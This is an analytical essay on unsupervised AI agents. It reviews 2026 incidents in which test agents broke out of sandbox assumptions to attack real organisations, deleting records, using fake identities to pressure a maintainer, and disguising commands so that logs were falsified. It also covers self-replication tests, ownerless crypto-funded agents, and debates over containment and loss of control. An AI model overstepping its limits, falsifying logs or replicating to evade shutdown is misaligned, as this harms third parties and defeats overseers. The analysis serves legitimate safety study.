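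Ending a run did not remove what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material from the earlier attacks in the package server's storage and used it to regain administrator access.

An ExploitGym agent could damage anything it could reach through a flaw in the package server, including systems on the internet, although someone might have calculated before the incident that it could damage only its own sandbox. A bound on damage that relies on isolation therefore holds only if every service the sandbox can contact is secure. Anyone who claims such a bound should list those services and work out how much an agent could reach if each one failed.

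Tighter permissions alone would not have stopped the agents from communicating. In May, agents wrote notes using a login that OpenAI had given to many runs, and OpenAI removed this login from new runs in early July. METR explains that the agents then communicated using only the access they needed to install software, because the server did not keep its users' activity separate. Giving each agent its own copy of the server would have prevented this.

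OpenAI concluded that it should never assume any single control is fully secure, and that its controls should be independent. Suppose two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing during a test. If their failures are independent, both fail in one test out of 10,000. If both depend on the same package server, one flaw can open them together, and the chance of both failing stays close to 1%. OpenAI is now building its network so that breaking one service is not enough to reach the internet.

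Logs of agents' actions also need protection, because a log that an agent can alter is a poor basis for counting its actions or deciding when to stop it. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small false passages, because agents had found a way to disguise some of their commands.

### A misconfigured test environment at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own security tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, provided by an outside company called Irregular, were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude therefore did not have to bypass any isolation to reach the internet.

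In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further in. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems.

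Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this at the time. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed either, although the earliest of the first six runs dated from April. The registry that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour. The research model stopped by itself when it concluded that its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic halted all its security tests on 23 July, the day its review began.

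If an environment assumed to be isolated can in fact reach the internet, a calculated bound on risk is unreliable, however careful the arithmetic. An operator can check for this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped in one such case.

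The false statement about internet access may also have made the breaches more likely. In July, Anthropic argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation after finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Its researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been chance.

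Accurate instructions about which systems were off limits would therefore probably have restrained Opus 4.7, but it is less clear that they would have restrained Mythos 5. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened had the environments been offline as intended.

### Permitted internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI's agents therefore did not need a security flaw or a configuration error to get online. AISI wanted them to be able to download tools and to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

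AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects.

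The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, and none of the agents tried to break out of it. But no technical limit stopped them from using the internet against strangers, and AISI had not forbidden it. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since other agents acted the same way despite having everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

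AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran. The unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July, so the time term in the bound formula would have been about three days despite the quick response.

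AISI could have claimed a limit on harm only for its own machines. Beyond them, the harm depended largely on how other people responded, and AISI accepts that in several cases only human vigilance prevented worse. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, explain why an operator has so little control there. When one organisation runs every agent in a system, it can change or stop any of them. When several organisations share a system, each depends partly on rules they have agreed. On the open internet, nobody is in charge of the whole system. AISI could switch off its own machines, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there, and only the maintainers could reject the code.

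AISI is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet its security tests can reach. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### Why the incidents give no rate for ordinary use

A single breach can disprove a claimed bound, but it takes much more evidence to estimate how often breaches happen. Anthropic's July review found about one breach in 23,500 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. AISI's figure comes from a single challenge with open internet access. Its runs were also not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left on GitHub. The rate also varied by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models.

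All the agents in these incidents were taking security tests in which they were told to attack something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This suggests that such breaches are much rarer in ordinary use, but it is OpenAI's own result from one test. Even a very low rate could produce some breaches if companies run agents often enough.

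Anthropic's experiments show how strongly a test's design affects its result. The company built a simulated security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways in roughly 30%. Few ordinary tasks leave an agent with no permitted way to succeed, so neither figure applies to an agent that books meetings or buys stationery.

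The published counts may also miss cases. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January incident, so it searched again through about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software picked out and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. In early September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, which Infosecurity Magazine calls the "German Wiki" incident. Unlike many companies that use agents for office work, all these organisations keep detailed records of what their agents do and have staff who can search them.

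## Institutional limits in identity checks, payments, law and liability

A company can limit what its agent does on the company's own machines, and other organisations can also limit the agent when it deals with the outside world. An agent that buys office supplies needs an account with a supplier, a way to pay and a server to run on. The supplier, the bank and the hosting company usually want a person or a registered company behind each account, because someone has to pay the bills and take responsibility for any damage.

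*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents remain tools because they cannot own assets or make contracts in their own right, or prove who they are without a human sponsor. The paper treats these limits as defects and proposes to fix them with blockchains, which are shared records that no single organisation controls. For anyone worried about unsupervised agents, these limits are a protection that the proposed fix would weaken.

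### Accounts, payments and contracts

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to confirm who their customers are, which they often do by comparing an identity document with a photograph of the applicant. Online shops and hosting companies tend to ask for less, perhaps a phone number and a working payment card. Reid and colleagues point out that the phone number or card may itself rest on an earlier identity check. Many companies can therefore end up relying on one bank's check, and a mistake in that check affects them all.

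An identity check stops an agent from opening an account without a named person, but an employee can still open one and give the agent the login. The check relies on that employee staying responsible for the account and doesn't show whether she is monitoring it. If she leaves the company, the agent can keep ordering supplies under her name until someone closes the account, although the supplier at least knows whom to pursue.

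Payment approval can add a person to a process that otherwise has none. A bank that sees an unusual purchase may ask the cardholder to confirm it on her phone, even if her employer never planned for anyone to approve the agent's orders. This works only if a person reads the request. If the bank sends the confirmation code to an inbox the agent can open, the agent can approve its own purchase.

Payment companies have started to build services for agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, some bank customers can use it to authorise an agent to complete purchases, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe have launched similar services. These services make unsupervised purchases easier, but they also tie each purchase to a cardholder, and a bank that can recognise an agent's payments could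 set a lower limit for them.

Contract law limits unsupervised agents less than one might expect. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. A company whose agent ordered 40,000 cartridges would therefore probably have to honour the order or negotiate its way out. That gives the company a reason to limit its agent and the supplier a reason to accept the order. A supplier that wanted more protection could require a named employee to sign any order above a certain value.

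Liability also falls on the owner. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An agent has no money or reputation to lose in the ordinary sense, but an owner who expects to pay for its mistakes will probably supervise it better or give it less access.

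The threat of a lawsuit deters owners less when they have little to lose. A company with $10,000 in the bank might run an agent that could cause $1 million of damage, and the victims could recover only a small part of it. They would also have to prove whose agent caused the harm. Even a successful lawsuit comes after the damage, so liability does not cap harm the way a prepaid card does.

### Tests of identity checks and self-replication

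In 2025, AISI tested whether agents could get past some of these barriers. AISI's *RepliBench* measures skills that an agent would need to self-replicate, or set up working copies of itself on other computers. The agent would have to obtain the model's weights, get money or computing power, run the model on a new machine, and keep it running there. The paper reports results for five leading models on 86 tasks of 20 kinds.

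Models failed completely at tasks that required them to get past a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with fabricated documents. AISI concluded that agents would find it hard to use ordinary banks without a person's help. But it expected scores on these tasks to rise substantially, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

The models did much better on tasks that did not require proof of identity. They could rent suitable computing power and handle cryptocurrency transactions, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task.

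That score counts a success if any one of ten attempts works. A model with a 7% chance of success at each independent attempt would have about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. This scoring method is a sensible way to find out whether a model has a skill at all, but it overstates the model's chances against a bank that blocks an applicant after three failures. AISI also used simulated versions of outside services where possible, so even a perfect score would not prove that an agent could fool a real bank.

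In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers 11 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were still better at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at setting up copies and keeping them running.

AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Its chances would be higher if it could keep trying and lower if its first attempt attracted attention. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

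In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the American organisation Palisade Research reports that models broke into test machines and set up working copies there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts to copy a different model. The agents did not rent the machines, so they never had to show identification or pay, and strict checks at hosting companies would not have stopped them.

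Experts disagree about how worrying AI self-replication is. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' view that self-replicating attacks could be much harder to stop, because shutting down one computer would leave the other copies running. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking methods. A criminal could also give an agent a stolen identity or a bank account, which would get it past the check that the models in RepliBench failed.

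Some checks depend on one person judging another's messages, as when a software maintainer refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's tests. IT Brief UK reports that the case suggests identity checks are a growing weakness for businesses. A maintainer who knows a contributor only by username has much less evidence of who they are than a bank does.

### Agents that pay their own way

The hardest case for institutions is an agent that earns its own money and has no owner who can stop it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes how close current technology is to producing such an agent. It defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that obtains the resources it needs and keeps operating without ongoing human participation.

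Qu and colleagues set out four levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so closing that account stops it no matter how much money it has. At Level 3, the agent can start copies of itself on other hosts. At Level 4, it can also change its methods and code when prices, rules or defences change.

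To reach Level 2, an agent has to break even:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected revenue over some period, and $C_{\text{op}}$ is its operating cost over that period. This cost includes language model use, server rental, other tools, transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

There is some evidence that an agent could cover its own running costs. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in roughly a week. They also cite a model that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. The two amounts are similar, but they come from different systems, so subtracting one from the other would not show an agent's profit. The blog income came through a publishing platform, which could have closed the account.

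For now, the evidence against agents being able to support themselves is stronger. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work successfully. Qu and colleagues accept that little evidence shows agents supporting themselves for long periods. Small errors build up over a long job, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can get worse at things it used to do well. Newer models may have improved on these results, but an agent also has to find customers who will pay it more than it spends.

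An agent can already hold money without a bank account. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and the holder does not have to prove they are a person. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that only explain transactions, leaving people or fixed programs to execute them, from agents that sign transactions and pay others themselves. Agents of the second kind can make payments without anyone's approval.

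*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes AI agents already in use that trade cryptocurrency, manage pools of assets and bet on prediction markets. It also describes x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins at a particular address, so an agent that pays in them is still subject to some institutional control.

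*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. A wallet lets software pay without waiting for human approval, but the operator can still shut down the model or the server. The survey also notes that software could already use conventional financial services. The objection holds for most products sold as "agentic wallets", which are at best Level 2 on Qu and colleagues' scale.

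It works less well against designs that also take control away from the operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent can create its key there, so the person who launched it cannot take its money or sign in its place. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) adds networks that sell computing power to anyone, including programs, without requiring an account.

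Both papers are speculative and describe agents that outlive their owners, but they cite a working example, Spore.fun. It launched in 2024 and runs language-model agents that have their own wallets and social media accounts. The agents issue digital tokens to cover their running costs and create successor agents. Some lines of agents survived in real markets and others died out.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* claims that no human can reach in and stop such agents. It may be true that nobody can give the software an order it has to obey, but people still have ways to stop it. The person who runs the processor can unplug it, even without being able to read what is inside. The agents also need a language model, people willing to buy their tokens, and a social media company willing to host their accounts. However, there may be no single supplier whose refusal would be enough to stop them.

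At Level 3, whether an agent survives depends on a race:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which new copies start working, and the right side is the rate at which others shut copies down. Suppose an agent has ten copies and starts three more each day. If hosting companies shut down two a day, the number of copies grows. If they shut down four a day, no copies are left after ten days.

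*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test of self-replication in which an automatic process regularly shuts down services to free up resources. Real shutdowns would be less regular. Copies that share a model provider, a payment method or a recognisable pattern of behaviour might all be shut down in an afternoon, even after weeks of multiplying faster than anyone closed them. A hosting company searching for every copy would also be harder to evade than the automatic process, since it could learn from each copy it found.

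Developers' wish to make money may make early self-copying agents easier to control. Qu and colleagues compare agents whose copies each keep their own earnings with agents that share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. A shared wallet lets the developer cut off the copies' money, and payments to the developer give investigators a trail to follow. Neither is possible with an agent whose developer has died or given up all control.

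### Whether the law can recognise an ownerless agent

A legal claim over harm caused by an agent normally needs a person or organisation as the defendant. Reid and colleagues observe that this becomes a problem if someone sets up an agent to act on its own behalf, or if the agent outlives its owner. They leave the question to lawmakers and legal scholars. A court might still hold the person who launched the agent responsible, but the victim would have to find that person, who would have to be alive and able to pay.

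One proposed answer is to put the agent inside a company with no human members. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American law on limited liability companies might already allow this. Someone would set up a company, write an agreement that commits it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. It is doubtful that a court would accept this, partly because many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Two such companies might avoid that rule on paper by owning each other, but a judge could easily see this as a trick.

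If courts did accept such a company, a victim could sue it and seize its assets. But the agent could also use the company's registered name to rent servers and sign contracts, including with suppliers that would have refused a program with no legal owner. The company might still have trouble opening a bank account, because anti-money-laundering rules in many countries require banks to find out which people own or control a company, and this one would have no such people.

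### Legal duties of human oversight

The main recent AI laws contain little about whether a system may run unsupervised. Of the four measures below, only the European one directly requires that people be able to oversee an AI system while it runs.

| Measure | Main requirement | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems | Autonomy itself, for those systems |
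| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety plans, and developers report critical incidents | What developers must publish and report |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | What developers must publish and report |
| White House accord | Companies adopt internal controls and outside auditing | Neither autonomy nor reach directly |

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The law does not generally require a person to approve each action. But when AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

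Article 14 would therefore rule out an unattended system that rejects job applicants, for example, if nobody could effectively oversee it. It would probably not apply to the agent that buys office supplies, because that is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone, because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law making this change had entered into force.

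California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models. Stix and colleagues explain that loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" that these developers should identify, respond to and report. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that kept trading for years after its owner died would not qualify on that ground if nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

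The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might persuade a company to supervise its agents more closely, but the accord does not specify which tasks need a person.

None of these measures specifies which accounts, networks or sums of money an unsupervised agent may use. Banking rules, which legislators wrote to catch money launderers, probably restrict such an agent's access more than any of the four measures do.

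### Dealings between agents of different organisations

Laws and contracts are easier to apply when one organisation runs all the agents involved. In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues examine what changes when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent. In one of their examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through the negotiation, which lasts several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

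Within a company, someone could cancel the order, but in a marketplace the seller may already have shipped the hardware or hired subcontractors, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority again just before it commits. The marketplace could also have both agents restate the terms, and hold each deal for a while before it becomes final.

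Restating the terms does not help if the two companies understand them differently. One company might use "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved a payment, and the other to mean only that the account has enough money. Each agent would then act correctly by its own company's definition, and neither company's records would show an error. The companies have to agree in advance on what such words mean.

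Disagreements are also hard to settle afterwards because each company keeps its own records. An investigator may see what the buyer's agent sent and what the seller's agent did next, but have no reliable way to connect the two. Reid and colleagues suggest shared identities for agents, logs that reveal tampering, and records that each company signs cryptographically. A signature would help a victim show whose agent was at fault because it stops a company from later disowning its own account of an event, although it does not prove that the event happened.

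Liability gives owners a reason to control their agents only if the agents' behaviour costs the owners something. Pricing agents can instead increase their owners' profits. If each agent learns that its rivals match every price cut, all of them may settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. These algorithms were not language models, but the owners gained at their customers' expense, so they had little reason to look for a problem. The marketplace or a regulator would have to detect it by monitoring prices across all sellers.

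On the open internet, an agent may not know whether it is dealing with one party or many. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers traced them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Someone with 88 agents could use one as a seller and have the other 87 praise it, and a buyer's agent that relied on reviews would see an excellent reputation.

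Tying every agent to a verified person would expose this, but nobody has the authority to issue such identities to all agents. A commercial platform can identify its own agents, but someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no equivalent issuer. No one has yet built a service for agents like Let's Encrypt, which Reid and colleagues say filled a similar gap for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates until nearly every site had one.

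Cancelling an agent's identity would also be difficult, since there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. But quick expiry could help limit the risk from an agent that nobody supervises. If a person had to renew the agent's credential, it would work like a short server lease, as long as the businesses the agent dealt with refused to trade without one.

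## Whether full autonomy is acceptable within limits, and whether limits last

A credential that a person has to renew lets an agent work unsupervised for a few weeks or months at a time, but someone still has to decide whether it should. Some researchers think nobody should build fully autonomous systems. Others would accept them under strict conditions, or treat the amount of supervision as a choice developers make for each product. Running a system unsupervised is only as safe as the limits around it, and Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that those limits will fail in the long run.

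### The case for a ban

Mitchell and colleagues argue against developing fully autonomous agents in three steps:

1. The more control users give up to a system, the greater the risks to people.
2. A system that writes and runs code beyond predefined constraints could override human control altogether, which makes some of the worst harms possible.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these risks, and systems that leave people some control offer a better balance.

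To support the first step, they drew on research, industry surveys and product marketing to examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. For five of them, including efficiency and equity, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For flexibility, privacy, safety and security, they conclude that it only increases risk. The other five suffer from flaws in the underlying language model, which greater autonomy tends to make worse.

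Their account of security explains why they draw the line at agents that write new code. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a route that the developers never considered. However, the review relies on reasoned judgements and does not measure how quickly risk rises from one level to the next.

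Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for human checking, and it is also evidence for limiting access, because the computers could raise an alarm but could not launch anything.

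Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Their most serious argument is that such a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that endangers humanity. They cite experiments in which leading models, when strongly pushed to pursue a goal, tried to disable the controls on them.

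Some of their 12 arguments have little to do with autonomy. For example, they cite a count of AI incidents in the news that stayed below 100 for about seven years and rose above 600 after February 2023. But the rise began a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, a chatbot that acted only when someone typed a message, and it probably reflects wider use and more reporting. They also argue that keeping people in oversight roles gives workers time to learn new skills. That may be a good reason to keep those workers employed, but it does not show that unsupervised systems are dangerous.

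Defenders of unattended systems can challenge the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit. Feng and colleagues point out that involving a user who can't follow complex information may introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone. Something similar happened at Knight Capital, where staff trying to fix the trading software spread the fault to seven more servers. An agent that works overnight in a sealed container also saves someone a night shift and can damage very little.

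Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that their definition already exempts such an agent, but this makes the ban much narrower. It would then forbid only systems without effective limits, which most people who accept full autonomy under conditions would not want to build either.

Adewumi and colleagues disagree more deeply with people who accept full autonomy within limits, because they would ban any system without human oversight, even if it were well contained. They reject the idea that people are a bottleneck, and argue that removing people would leave them without a meaningful contribution to make. They also oppose any expiry date for the ban, since some of their arguments would apply however good AI became. But they let developers decide what responsible oversight means in each use, so the ban would permit a great deal of unsupervised work if a monthly review counted as oversight.

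One of their own examples also suggests that setting goals is the wrong place to draw the line. They consider an autonomous weapon with no human oversight a threat to human existence even if it can only adapt to its surroundings and cannot choose its own objectives. That weapon is dangerous because it has access to lethal force.

### Three conditions for full autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable because the people a system works for lose control of it. They allow an exception if the system meets all three of their conditions. Its efficacy, or power to affect its environment, must be wholly contained. Its capabilities must be significantly limited. They must also be "robustly aligned", which roughly means that the system reliably uses them as people intend.

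It is not obvious that a system needs to meet all three. Removing them one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Condition removed | Example of what remains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A simple, well-behaved program that emails meeting reminders | Small mistakes that reach real people |
| Alignment | A weak game-playing program that cheats inside its game | Very little |
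| Limited capability | A powerful, apparently well-behaved model in a sandbox | A hidden fault in its behaviour, combined with a way out |

The first two examples seem acceptable without supervision. The third is much harder to accept because, although it meets two of the conditions, both are hard to verify. In a perfectly sealed environment, neither the system's aims nor its abilities would matter to anyone outside. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that safety researchers worry highly capable agents could escape confinement, and the breaches of summer 2026 showed that the worry was justified. Limiting capability therefore matters mainly because it makes containment more dependable, while alignment protects people if containment still fails.

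A strict rule requiring all three would also cause practical problems. Researchers often run a model without step-by-step approval to find out whether it is aligned, so they cannot always prove alignment first. And a system whose effects are fully contained cannot do most useful jobs. An agent that buys office supplies spends real money, so it would fail the first condition even if it behaved perfectly and had a budget of only $5,000.

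A more workable rule would require a bound on harm that the owner and everyone else affected could accept, and evidence that the system is too weak to break it. Alignment would add protection, which would matter more where the bound is uncertain. The rule would let the ordering agent work alone with a prepaid card, but not with access to the company's customer records, because a spending limit doesn't cap the damage from a leak.

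Any such conditions describe a system only as it was when someone checked it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a new tool, more memory or a different deployment can turn the same model into a very different kind of agent, and they ask at what point it becomes a different agent altogether. They recommend regularly reappraising each deployment, which is sensible but requires a person to check again. In practice, this approach would permit full autonomy between inspections, and the time between them would become one of the most important limits.

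### Autonomy as a design choice

According to Feng and colleagues, the developer decides how often an agent consults its user, whatever the agent's abilities. Full autonomy is therefore the developer's choice, and a customer or regulator can ask the developer to justify it.

They doubt there will often be good ones, because they think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for tasks where human involvement would make the results worse and for agents in closed environments. Their position is therefore close to that of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, although it starts from a different question.

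Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make developers keep to their choices. An outside body, such as AISI or METR, would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it acts at that level and no higher, and the certifying body would run its own private tests. A change in the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate. For example, if an office connected its ordering agent to the payroll system, the developer would have to apply again.

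In the test they suggest for assigning levels, the examiner first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and rates it fully autonomous if it reaches a pass mark. If it fails, a user becomes more involved in each new round until it passes. An agent that never consults anyone but does the work badly would therefore miss the highest rating. This is a flaw, because an examiner should catch an agent that orders 40,000 cartridges unasked. For safety purposes, it would be better to record whether the agent stops to ask, whatever the quality of its work.

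A more basic objection is that the choice may not last. Users may start approving the agent's requests without checking them, and customers may prefer a rival's agent that asks for approval less often.

Feng and colleagues could answer that a decision made under pressure is still a decision. Developers can also build the approval step into software outside the model, so that the agent cannot skip it. But a customer can still turn the approval step off, and a developer can still sell a version without one.

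### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues recommend tight limits on what AI systems can reach, but they expect people to loosen them. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems continue to become more capable, including in ways that could contribute to loss of control.
2. Limits make a system less useful, so companies and governments have growing reasons to relax them, especially if they fear falling behind a competitor.
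3. A sufficiently advanced system might also gain access for itself, by persuading people to grant it or by exploiting security flaws.
4. Through either route, society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could obtain by itself, enough ability and access to cause loss of control if it malfunctions.
5. Eventually, such a system malfunctions and people lose control.

They compare the state of vulnerability to a powder keg, which needs only a spark. The spark could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working properly. Their example of a malfunction is an early language model that explained the word "distribute" when users asked what one rare string of letters referred to.

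Pure malfunctions would remain even if researchers solved alignment completely. Engineers often discover them only when they happen, so nobody could show in advance that a system would never have one. Stix and colleagues add that the risk changes whenever a system's abilities, access or use changes. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the chance of a malfunction is zero.

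The second step is plausible, and the third is at least possible. The move from the fourth to the fifth is weaker. Even if a system controlled a power grid, its giving a faulty definition of "distribute" would be harmless in most places. Loss of control requires a particular kind of malfunction at a point where nothing else stops it, and the argument does not show how common such malfunctions are.

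Stix and colleagues also argue that we should assume such a malfunction will happen, since nobody can prove that it won't. This is a reasonable rule for emergency planning but a much less convincing prediction, because a lack of proof that something is safe does not show how likely it is to fail. They describe their argument as theoretical and do not estimate the probability.

### What "eventually" requires

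Suppose that, once society is in a state of vulnerability, $p_1$ is the chance of losing control in the first year, $p_2$ is the chance in the second year if the first passes safely, and so on. The chance of at least one loss of control within $n$ years is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The table uses invented figures, and every row starts with a chance of 2% a year.

| Yearly chance | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 100 years |
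|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| Halves every five years | 14% | 18% | 18% |
| Doubles every ten years | 18% | 90% | Almost 100% |

If the yearly chance of losing control stays at 2%, loss of control becomes more likely than not after 35 years, and close to certain over a long enough period. If the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every five years, it never reaches zero, but the cumulative chance never rises much above 18%, because the yearly chances add up to only 20% however many years one includes. Loss of control becomes practically certain only if the yearly chances add up without limit.

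Even then, "eventually" can be too far off to matter. Suppose the chance of losing control is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second, 0.67% in the third, and so on, always 2% divided by the number of the year. The sum of these chances grows without limit, so loss of control is certain in the end, but it would take roughly 600 trillion years for the chance that it has happened to reach 50%.

The argument therefore needs a premise about how fast the risk falls, if it falls at all. Stix and colleagues argue that each change to a system or its use brings new chances of failure, which is one reason to doubt that the risk will fall. Growth in the number of systems could also keep the total risk from falling. If 20,000 powerful systems each had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing loss of control, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would be about 2%. If engineers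 halved the risk from each system every five years but the number of systems doubled in the same time, the total would stay at about 2%. To halve the total over those five years, they would have to make each system four times safer.

On the other hand, people learn from failures they survive. Waymo recalled its cars after they drove into closed lanes, and companies may similarly repair AI systems after smaller accidents. How much they can learn depends on how severe the first failures are, which we can't tell from the claim that limits will "eventually" fail.

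Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" for everything from a disaster costing about $1.4 billion to human extinction. If the chance of a loss of control is 2% every year, and one in a hundred such events would cause extinction, then over 35 years the chance of at least one loss of control is 51% and the chance of extinction is about 0.7%. Many people would find 0.7% far too high, but an argument that a loss of control is coming doesn't show how bad it will be.

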